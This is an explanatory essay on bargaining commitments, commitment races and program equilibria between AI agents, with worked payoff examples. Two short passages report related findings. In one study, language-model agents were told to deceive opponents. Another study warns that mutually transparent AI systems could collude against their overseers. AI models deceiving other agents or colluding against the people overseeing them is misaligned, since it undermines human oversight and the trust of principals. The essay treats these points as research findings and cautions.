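# Conditional and revisable commitments: designs meant to prevent incompatible demands

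## How commitments come to clash, and what a better design must do

In game theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent, such as a person, firm, state or AI system, places on its own future actions and that others can observe or verify. For example, a buyer might sign away the right to pay more than a certain price, or a government's legislature might forbid it to lower a tariff. Commitments make cooperation easier because others have little reason to rely on a promise that can be dropped at will. But two sides can each commit to a demand before either learns of the other's, and then find that no outcome satisfies both. Carrying out these incompatible commitments produces a conflict that neither side wanted.

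Economists, AI researchers, diplomats and lawyers have proposed ways to keep commitments from leading to incompatible demands. Some proposals make the commitment conditional: the action it requires depends on what the other side does, has committed to, or would have done. Others make it revisable, so that the agent can withdraw or change it under stated conditions, after a stated time, or by accepting a stated penalty. But an opponent can often exploit this flexibility. Two small games show why.

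### Dividing a pie

Two players divide a pie worth 100 by each naming a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get 0, which is the disagreement outcome: what each side gets without an agreement.

A change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one player better off is a Pareto improvement. Any division of the pie, such as 50–50, 60–40 or 99–1, is a Pareto improvement on both players getting nothing. So both have reason to settle, but the rules don't determine which division to choose. Choosing one is difficult because, as Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining*, at any point in the range at least one party would have been willing to retreat further, and the other party knows it.

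Schelling argued that bargaining power often comes from the ability to bind oneself. Suppose the first player commits to a demand of 60 and the second player sees it. The second player will now get 40 by asking for 40 and nothing by asking for more, so a self-interested player asks for 40. The first player gets 10 more than an even split by giving up the ability to accept less, without being richer, stronger or more patient.

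This works only if the second player believes it. If the first player merely announces 60, the second can hold out for 50, knowing that the first would rather come down to 50 than end with 0. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out, even when doing so hurts the agent. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer a total of more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to them, so the buyer's claim that they won't pay more is now true. Schelling also saw that the seller could undo this commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

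Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to gain credibility: reducing one's own freedom of action, manipulating future payoffs, and manipulating risk. The house bet changes payoffs. The scientific background to Schelling's Nobel Prize (2005) gives an example of reducing freedom of action, in which a general burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy can see they will not retreat. Union officials do something similar, in Schelling's account, when they persuade their members before a wage negotiation that anything much under $2 would be a failure. Once talks begin, the officials cannot accept $1.60 even if they want to. Reinhard Selten later formalized these ideas, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005).

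### Two demands of 60

Everything so far assumes that one side commits and the other sees it in time. Schelling dropped that assumption in a thought experiment about a culture where the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins. If two parties there bargain by letter, each is bound on signing, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before the other's letter comes, and if they have committed to incompatible prices, there is no sale.

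The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, describes the same accident in its April 2026 agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each verifies the other's demand only after a delay. During that delay, both lock in 60%. In the pie game, the demands add up to 120, and each side gets 0.

One might expect the danger of a collision to scare both sides off. It does so only in part. Suppose that two players who both hold back split the pie evenly, and that a player who holds back and then meets a locked demand of 60 takes the remaining 40. Let *p* be the chance that the other side has already locked in 60. Then:

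- locking in 60 is worth 60(1 − *p*) on average;
- holding back is worth 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*).

Locking in is the better choice whenever *p* is below 1/5. If each side locks in with probability exactly 1/5, neither can do better by changing strategy. Both then lock in at one meeting out of 25, and each averages 48, compared with 50 if both had held back. The loss looks small because the disagreement outcome here is only 0, but it grows quickly when that outcome is a war.

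A side could demand 60 but drop the demand if it discovers that the other side has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds that this may not help. If the other side can see that the demand for 60 will be dropped, it has a reason to demand 90, leaving the flexible side with 10. Each side may foresee this and keep its unconditional demand. Unconditional commitments may also be the easiest to make. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 survey, points out that a unilateral commitment of this kind requires only that an agent can shape its own incentives or options, though the survey also rates conditional commitments as potentially much more powerful.

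### Chicken

In the pie game, a player who gives in still gets something, and a clash only wastes the pie. The game of Chicken is harsher. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going straight ("dare"). The payoffs are below, with the row driver's listed first.

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Dare | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

A driver who loses face gets −1, the winner gets 5, and each driver gets −100 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel before the other has done anything wins, because the other must now choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −100.

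What if neither can see what the other has done? Let *q* be the probability that the other driver swerves. Daring is worth 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*), or 105*q* − 100. Swerving is worth −(1 − *q*), or *q* − 1. Daring is better only if

105*q* − 100 > *q* − 1, that is, *q* > 99/104,

which is about 95%. A driver should need a great deal of confidence before daring blind.

But such confidence can be wrong. Suppose both drivers are 97% sure that the other will swerve. Each then expects 1.85 from daring and −0.03 from swerving, so both dare and both lose 100, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this miscoordination, where each side plays its part in a different efficient outcome. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each expects the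 other to give way and insists on its own principal's favourite slot, so no meeting takes place, although both principals would have preferred any of the three possible slots to none. The assistants can make conditional commitments because they are programs that can read each other's code, but this ability does not by itself prevent miscoordination.

### The commitment race

If committing first is an advantage, each side has a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) states this worry in general form. It concerns consequentialists, meaning here agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how the present situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats. Two agents of this kind therefore each gain by committing before they learn what the other has committed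 to, a situation called a commitment race.

Who is "first" in this race depends on what each agent knows about the other when it chooses, not on clock time, because an agent that has learned of a commitment will adjust to it. Schelling noticed a version of this in bargaining by letter, where the advantage may go to the party known to be unavailable for messages, since no message can deter that party from committing. Agents therefore gain by committing while they still know little, but commitments made in ignorance are the most likely to be foolish or to collide. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two advanced AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later, they are locked into war.

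### Four tests

A design meant to prevent such collisions has to do several things at once. These four questions apply to every candidate.

1. Is it credible? Others must have reason to expect that the agent will act as the commitment requires, including when some other action would by then suit it better. They must also be able to see the commitment. Schelling called a commitment the other side cannot see or understand a needless surrender of flexibility.

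2. Is it unexploitable? A policy is exploitable if others do better by making an unfair demand of it than by making a fair one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use a stricter definition for programs that choose between cooperating and defecting (taking advantage of a partner who cooperates). Their unexploitable program never cooperates with one that defects against it. In bargaining, a policy may occasionally accept a bad deal and still pass, provided that unfair demands do not pay on average.

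3. Does it avoid conflict, both against itself and against other reasonable designs? Success against an exact copy is not enough. Barasz and colleagues discuss a program that cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit it, and two copies get along perfectly. But two versions written in slightly different notation defect against each other, and the paper compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

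4. Would a self-interested agent adopt it? Everyone may be better off if everyone adopts a design, and each may still decline. DiGiovanni and colleagues take up the worry that players will turn down a Pareto improvement for fear of losing bargaining power. A design that fails here may still be good advice for a charitable agent, but it will not spread among agents that look after themselves.

The two simplest policies, "always yield" and "never yield", show how these demands pull against one another.

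An agent that always yields waits for the other side's demand and asks for whatever is left. This policy is credible because, once the other side has locked in 99, taking 1 is better than taking 0. It also never causes a conflict, just as a driver who always yields never crashes into anyone. But no policy is easier to exploit. If we provisionally call an even split fair, a fair demand against it earns 50, while an unfair one can earn 99. Self-interested agents would also not all keep this policy, because on a road where everybody swerves, any driver who switches to daring gets 5 instead of 0.

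Never yielding reverses most of this. If an agent demands 60 whatever happens, its commitment is credible as long as some device truly binds it. It also cannot be exploited, because anyone who asks it for more than a fair share gets nothing. But when it meets a copy of itself, both demand 60 and both get nothing. It also gets nothing against a moderate agent that insists on 50, because 60 and 50 add up to more than 100. In Chicken, two drivers who never yield lose 100 each.

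Whether a self-interested agent would choose to be unyielding depends on whom it expects to meet. If drivers can't see each other's policies, daring is better than swerving only when more than 99 in 104 of the others swerve. If others can see a driver's policy before they act, a driver who always yields gets −1 against every self-interested opponent, because they all dare. One who never yields gets 5 against those same opponents, but −100 against any who have committed to dare no matter what. If a share *p* of opponents have made that commitment, never yielding is better than always yielding when 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* > −1, which means *p* must be below 6/105, or about 5.7%. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin analyse a similar game in which the payoff from a crash is only −10 and the threshold is one in ten.

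Macé and colleagues also find a conflict between the second and fourth tests that careful reasoning does not remove. Suppose a driver, Alice, has committed never to yield and has not even conceived of opponents who are bound to dare whatever she does. An ordinary opponent dares on purpose, which makes Alice think of this possibility. If she reconsiders, judges such opponents common enough to fear, and swerves, the ordinary opponent has exploited her willingness to reconsider. If she refuses to reconsider, she can't be exploited this way, but she will crash into every opponent who really is bound. Macé and colleagues show that when agents can become aware of new possibilities like this, no policy can in general be both unexploitable and the best one by the agent's own revised judgement. They would accept some exploitation to get the better policy.

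## Commitments conditional on the other side's commitment or reasoning

A driver who makes a conditional commitment can treat bullies and fair partners differently, while one who always yields or never yields treats them the same.

The simplest conditional commitments depend on the other side's action, as when a shop promises to match any competitor's price. A commitment can also depend on the other side's commitment. Kalai et al. (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, point out that legal contracts work this way, since each party commits to honour the contract only if the other does too. Finally, a commitment can depend on the reasoning that produced the other side's commitment. Suppose two of a country's rivals each have a law against making concessions. One passed its law a century ago for domestic reasons, and the other passed an identical law last month because it expected the country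 to back down. The country could commit to give way to the first rival and stand firm against the second.

### When each choice waits for the other

Conditional commitments, unlike unconditional ones, can fail to determine a single outcome. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Other pairs of promises allow more than one outcome. If two players each commit to copy the other, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting.

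Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In the retailers' case, each advertisement could promise a price $50 below the price *printed* in the other advertisement. If both print $500, both sell at $450. In their model, a "commitment device" is a rule that picks one definite action for each device the other side might choose.

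The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what such devices can achieve. These are the payoffs used by Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so without commitments both defect and get 1 each. If one player cooperates with probability *c* and the other independently cooperates with probability *q*, the first gets 1 + 3*q* − *c* on average.

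In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a divorcing couple faces this dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are aggressive towards everyone. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. Neither has reason to switch, because a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or to no lawyer, faces an aggressive opponent and gets at most 1.

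The example assumes that lawyers know each other's type. Researchers have mostly used computer programs to study how a real device could recognise another.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player can gain by submitting a different one.

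The oldest solution compares source code. McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 each described the program mentioned earlier, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This avoids circularity because the program can compare two texts without running either. If both players submit it, both get 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. But it defects against copies with even trivial edits.

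Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although this looks circular because each needs a proof about the other's search for a proof. The result follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let A be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates and B the claim that the second one does. The argument runs as follows.

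1. By the first program's code, if B is provable, then A is true. By the second program's code, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 are themselves provable, so Löb's theorem applies to the claim "A and B", which must therefore be provable.
4. Each program finds its proof, and both cooperate.

If FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it, so no program can take advantage of it. Critch later showed that the argument still works when programs search only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length, so a computer could in principle run FairBot.

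The outcome depends heavily on which action requires proof. FairBot's mirror image *defects* if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it cooperates by default, because Löb's theorem lets each copy prove that the other will defect. How it fares against FairBot was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled it for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and the proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates.

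Barasz and colleagues consider it a shortcoming that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, because it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Their PrudentBot adds a second check, cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This is a modest step towards conditioning on the other side's reasons, since PrudentBot distinguishes opponents whose cooperation depends on receiving cooperation in return from opponents that cooperate unconditionally.

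### A worked example: simulation that stops

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible to find. Running the other program is often easier, but if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple fix. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate and get 3.

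Could a player do better with some other program? Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that the other player's program cooperates with probability *c*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9*c*, and the other player gets

1 + 3(0.1 + 0.9*c*) − *c* = 1.3 + 1.7*c*.

Always defecting earns 1.3 and always cooperating earns 3, so cooperation is the best reply. For any ε, the payoff is 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*, so the equilibrium holds for ε up to 2/3.

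This program sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects, so it fails the strict definition of unexploitability that Barasz and colleagues use. It passes the looser test because, when ε is 0.1, exploiting it earns an average of 1.3, while cooperating with it earns 3. A smaller ε reduces the loss but increases the running time, because the chain of simulations has an average length of roughly 1/ε. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the defector's average payoff from 1.3 to 1.03 and lengthens the average chain from about 10 simulations to about 100.

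The table below shows what each program earns, on average, against four opponents.

| Program | Exact copy | Copy with trivial edits | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares source code | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Simulates, ε = 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

Oesterheld proved that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate in every pairing, as long as PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that cooperates with a defector with probability ε. This is encouraging for the third test, avoiding conflict with other reasonable designs, because programmers who had never spoken could pick different methods and their programs would still cooperate. The program that compares source code, by contrast, defects against all three.

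With three players, simulation runs into trouble again because each program must simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each simulated program receives a shortened version of it, so the depth of simulation is limited. They also show that without shared randomness, programs of this type cannot reach every outcome that programs that compare source code can.

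### What the folk theorems establish

A folk theorem describes all the payoffs that players can get in some equilibrium. Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games, programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the highest payoff a player can secure when the others try to minimize it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 1.

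Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but so do many lopsided deals. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player cooperating 60% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 3.4 and the second gets 1.8. The second player accepts this because the first player's program defects against any program other than the agreed one, so deviating would give the second player at most 1. The deal would still be an equilibrium if the first player cooperated only one time in three, which would give the first player about 3.67 and the second exactly 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

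Kalai and colleagues extended the result to outcomes that require the players to coordinate their randomness. In one of their games, two players each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2; if only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0; if neither fights, both get 0. If the players randomise independently and fight with the same probability, they can get at most 3⅛ each on average, when that probability is 5/8. They would average 5 each if a fair coin decided which of them fights, and commitment devices can replace the coin. Each player secretly picks the number 1 or 2, and the devices give the 10 to one player if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. A player who picks at random has an even chance of getting the 10 whatever the other does, so the players don't need a trusted third party to toss a coin.

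### Adding private information

So far each side has known what every outcome is worth to the other. In real disputes, each often has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers this case, but only for incentive-compatible payoffs, where no player would gain by pretending to have different information. This restriction rules out some of the best outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, removed it by letting players commit to reveal verifiable information if the other side has made a suitable commitment.

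Their motivating example is a war. With illustrative numbers, suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 would win with probability 70% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, and only country 2 knows which. War is therefore worth 50 to a strong country 2 and 10 to a weak one. Country 1 can safely offer 50, or offer 10 and risk a war that would be worth 10 to it. If *s* is the probability that the army is strong, the low offer is worth 90(1 − *s*) + 10*s* to country 1, which is more than 50 whenever *s* is below one half. Country 1 then makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

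In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong country 2 might not invite inspectors because they would also learn the location of a weak point, which country 1 could then attack. Conditional disclosure lets country 2 admit inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point and to offer a strong opponent, say, 60. Country 2 then gets 60 instead of the 50 it would get from war, and country 1 gets 40 instead of 10.

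DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each player, given what that player knows, at least as well off as under the worst punishment the others could impose. They also give a version that uses simulation, which players can exploit slightly. If no payoff exceeds 100 and ε is 1%, a player can gain up to about 2 by deviating. In practice, showing someone your source code may already reveal your secrets. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the commitments allow. They say that neither the AI systems nor the human institutions of their time had the transparency this requires.

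### Experiments with language models

Language models can read and write strategic programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time after they had scrambled every name in the code.

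Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of 10 runs, a pair of agents wrote new programs 10 times, and they could study the opponent's previous program before each rewrite. Each pair of programs played a ten-round game. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive and purely self-interested agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful types spread, agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could end up all cooperative or all deceptive. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, purely self-interested agents took over.

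These results are weaker evidence for conditional commitments than they may seem. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten versions and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents drifted towards simple strategies like tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Players in a ten-round game can reward and punish each other through their moves, so the cooperation did not depend on reading the opponent's code, which is the distinguishing feature of program games.

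Duclaux and colleagues studied the one-shot game, where reading code is essential. They used agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to write most of a 159,000-line formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It covers the outcome of each pairing of eight programs, including FairBot, though two outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the other player −1. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both sides cooperate with probability 11/18 and each averages 1.5. The team also simulated populations starting from random mixtures of the eight programs. All of them ended in full cooperation under one assumption about the unsolved problem, and 95.9% did under the opposite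 assumption.

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. Cooperation generally increased with transparency, except in some narrow ranges where transparency was low. They also prove that if each player can secretly replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, conditional commitments add nothing, and the only stable outcome in pure strategies is again mutual defection. They see the link between transparency and cooperation partly as a warning, because AI systems that can read one another could also cooperate against the people overseeing them.

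### Agreeing to cooperate, but on what?

Conditional commitments work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and "cooperate" means the same thing for all the programs described above. These commitments even remove the reason to race to commit first, since a player who locks in defection before meeting FairBot gets 1 instead of 3.

Dividing a pie is harder because a program must specify which division counts as cooperation. Suppose two players each submit a version of FairBot that demands 50 if it can prove that the other will demand 50 or less, and otherwise demands 100. By Löb's theorem, they split the pie evenly. Now suppose each program instead demands 60 if it can prove that the other will demand 40 or less, and otherwise demands 100. Neither program ever demands less than 60, so neither can prove that the other will demand 40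 or less. Both demand 100 and get 0, so the demands are incompatible even though the programs are transparent, credible and conditional.

The folk theorem does not determine which division players will choose in the pie game, since it allows every one from 100–0 to 0–100. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in which the estate agent has a large stack of possible contracts and none takes effect unless the buyer and seller both sign it. They think talking beforehand makes it fairly likely that the two will sign the same one. But the buyer and seller prefer different contracts, and each would like to be the one committed to signing only their preferred contract. A coin toss could divide the gains fairly, but only if both sides preferred it to holding out for more.

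A program could avoid the clash by accepting whatever division the other program targets, but others could then exploit it like any agent that always yields. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld sketches a compromise in which a program keeps cooperating to some extent with a partner whose idea of cooperation is biased towards itself, but punishes the partner enough to remove any gain from the bias.

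## Why yielding to firm commitments invites them

Anyone can exploit an agent that always gives way, but perhaps an agent could give way only when it has to. The simplest conditional design makes a firm demand with one exception: "I hold to my demand unless you are already bound to an incompatible one." In the pie game, an agent with this yielding clause demands 60, but takes whatever is left if it sees that the other side has irrevocably demanded more than 40. It therefore never holds to a demand that is incompatible with a firm one it can see. Unlike an agent that always yields, it also gets 60 from anyone who can't or doesn't commit.

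### What the objection assumes

In a footnote of its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk objects that the other side will respond by demanding more.

1. The other side can see the clause.
2. Against an agent with the clause, the other side does best by binding itself to a high demand.
3. Each side foresees this, so it drops the clause and makes its own demand unconditional.

Programs that read each other's code can see a yielding clause without extra effort. This visibility is useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because anyone who reads FairBot's code learns that they won't gain by defecting against it. But when a program has a yielding clause, others can see from its code that they will gain by committing firmly.

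An agent could benefit from keeping the clause secret, because an opponent who took the demand of 60 to be unconditional would settle for 40. But unless others can inspect the agent's commitment, they have no reason to believe it will hold to 60. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner count transparency between agents among the main advantages of having language models play through programs, and a hidden clause would lose that advantage. Secrecy also may not work, because an opponent who only suspects the clause can have enough reason to be firm.

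The claim that high demands work is the most secure part of the argument. An opponent gains one point for every extra point it commits to demanding, so against opponents that commit this way, a clause that yields to firm commitments is as exploitable as always yielding.

An opponent who has decided to be firm also has little reason to stop at 60. If the other side is also firm at 60, any demand above 40 causes a clash, so demanding 90 is no worse than demanding 60. If the other side has the yielding clause, demanding 90 earns 30 more.

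An unconditional demand is the better choice only for an agent that thinks the other side is likely enough to yield. If both sides firmly demand 60, both get nothing, whereas yielding to a firm demand of 60 still earns 40. How likely the other side must be to yield depends on the payoffs.

### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni and colleagues give payoffs for their example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting, which they call the Scheduling Game. A meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second. Slot 2 reverses these values, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal submits a program without knowing which one the other will submit, but the programs can read each other. Suppose only two programs are available:

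- The firm program always names its own principal's favourite slot.
- The yielding program names the other principal's favourite slot if it is facing the firm program. Otherwise, it names its own principal's favourite.

These are the resulting payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other submits yielding | Other submits firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Firm | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the other principal submits the yielding program. The firm program is then worth 3*q* on average and the yielding program 1 − *q*, so the firm program is better whenever *q* is above 1/4. If each principal thinks the other is equally likely to submit either program, each expects 1.5 from the firm program and 0.5 from the yielding one, so both submit the firm program and no meeting takes place.

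Two yielding programs also fail to meet, because each checks whether the other is the firm program, finds that it isn't, and insists on its own slot. A broader clause, under which each program yields whenever the other will insist, would be circular, since meeting in slot 1 and meeting in slot 2 would both satisfy it.

A principal might put *q* above 1/4 because of the merits DiGiovanni and colleagues see in the yielding program, which gets its principal's favourite slot from programs that give way and avoids a clash with the firm one. A principal who finds this argument convincing may well expect the other principal, if they have heard it too, to be convinced and submit the yielding program. That expectation makes the firm program the better choice.

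If each principal submits the yielding program with probability 1/4, neither can gain by changing strategy. The assistants then agree on a slot only when exactly one program yields, which happens with probability 3/8. Each principal's average payoff is 0.75, so both would do better with slot 3, which is worth 1 to each.

Programmers could prevent the clash between two yielding programs by having them toss a fair coin to choose between slots 1 and 2. Each principal then averages 2, and no arrangement that treats them equally can give them more. The yielding program is now worth (1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 1 + *q*, while the firm program is still worth 3*q*. This raises the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2, but a principal who is confident that the other will yield still does better by being firm. To change that, the yielding side would have to make firm demands less profitable, for instance by sometimes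 refusing them.

### Careless and strategic clashes

The argument applies well beyond meetings. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that agents in general have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. An agent that waits to learn the other side's demand can adjust its own to fit, but it can no longer influence the other side's demand by making a commitment.

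An agent can also reduce this dependence without eliminating it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents who fear exploitation may base their demands on coarse facts about each other and ignore the details. For example, a seller might check whether a buyer has the authority to sign but refuse to open the letter containing the buyer's final offer.

DiGiovanni uses the general argument to distinguish two ways commitments can clash. A clash is careless if a side overlooked something it could have taken into account without losing bargaining power. Suppose two business partners each commit to insisting on half the profits of a joint venture. One measures profits before marketing costs, which gives 120, and the other measures them after, which gives 100. They therefore demand 60 and 50, but there is only 100 to divide. If neither chose their measure to gain an advantage, both would gladly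 have added "unless we turn out to be measuring different things" to their commitments.

A clash is strategic if each side saw the risk and took it because it expected to gain on average. When *q* is 1/2, for example, adding a yielding clause to the firm program would cut a principal's expected payoff from 1.5 to 0.5. Conditional commitments can prevent careless clashes, since agents have no reason to leave out the necessary conditions, but they do not prevent strategic clashes, where each side expects to gain by leaving those conditions out.

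DiGiovanni finds the same limit for updateless agents, which follow the policy that would have looked best before they learned what they now know. An updateless agent can work out later what it would have wanted to commit to, so it has less need to bind itself in a hurry and could avoid careless commitments. But if two updateless agents both disregard each other's demands to protect their bargaining power, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's choices, and each will dare if it started out confident enough that the other would swerve.

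The two kinds of clash can overlap in practice, because an agent that hurries to commit for strategic reasons may commit carelessly. A clause for correcting honest mistakes would help, but it would also give an opponent a reason to present a strategic demand as a correction.

### Letting the earlier commitment stand

The word "already" in the yielding clause suggests a tie-break: the side that committed later yields. Suppose one AI commits to demanding 60% of a resource at noon, another does the same at 12:01, and each verifies the other's commitment at 12:05. If both have the clause and trust the timestamps, the second AI then yields and there is no conflict. Unlike the simple yielding clause, the tie-break also gives an opponent no benefit from committing late.

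This rule works only if both sides accept it and neither can backdate its commitment. An outside body could register commitments and enforce their order. But even if the order is perfectly enforced, the tie-break that prevents the collision still rewards committing early. In the Scheduling Game, the side that commits first gets 3 and the other gets 1, so each would give up anything worth less than 2 to be first, including time it could have used to find out more.

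Timestamps may also be the wrong measure, because who is first in a commitment race depends on what each agent knew, not on clock time. If an AI predicts that another will commit at 12:01 and therefore commits at noon, it has the earlier timestamp even though it was responding to the other AI. If two AIs commit without knowing about each other's commitments, neither is first in this sense, and they can use timestamps to break the tie only if both have accepted that convention.

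### Agents that reason alike

Suppose both principals reason the same way and know it. Each might conclude that the other will submit the same program it does. A principal that submits a firm program would then face a firm opponent and get nothing.

This doesn't help the original yielding program, because two yielding programs also get nothing. It does help the repaired version, which averages 2 against itself. The similarity can be partial. Suppose the other principal's choice mirrors one's own with probability *r* and is otherwise certain to be the repaired yielding program, the case that most favors being firm. The firm program is then worth 3(1 − *r*) and the repaired program 2, so being firm is better only if *r* is below 1/3. For two copies of one AI model with matching instructions, *r* might well be higher than that.

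The calculation assumes that an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other principal's choice, or as determining it. An agent that counts only what its choice causes will ignore *r*, because the other principal chooses without seeing that choice.

DiGiovanni also doubts that agents with different origins would reason similarly enough. Even if they shared a decision theory (a general standard for what makes a choice rational), they might not share a decision procedure. They could model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where the ideal calculation is too hard.

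Success would not necessarily make their procedures converge either. How well a bargaining method works depends on the other party, so an AI that has mostly dealt with pushovers may learn different habits from one that has mostly dealt with hardliners. An agent that is confident the other side will concede also has an incentive to deliberately avoid mirroring the other's reasoning when it decides.

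### Agents too capable to collide

A more common reply is that agents clever enough to make such commitments would also foresee the loss. DiGiovanni answers that an agent can foresee the risk of conflict and still find it worth taking. For example, the principal submits the firm program when *q* is 1/2 despite foreseeing an even chance of getting nothing.

Foresight prevents the clash only if it changes what each side expects of the other, and it can lead them to expect either more firmness or more yielding. A principal who expects the other to foresee the loss and yield has a reason to be firm. DiGiovanni argues that greater capability can help agents reach an outcome they already agree on, but that in bargaining the obstacle is another agent, whose capability may be growing too.

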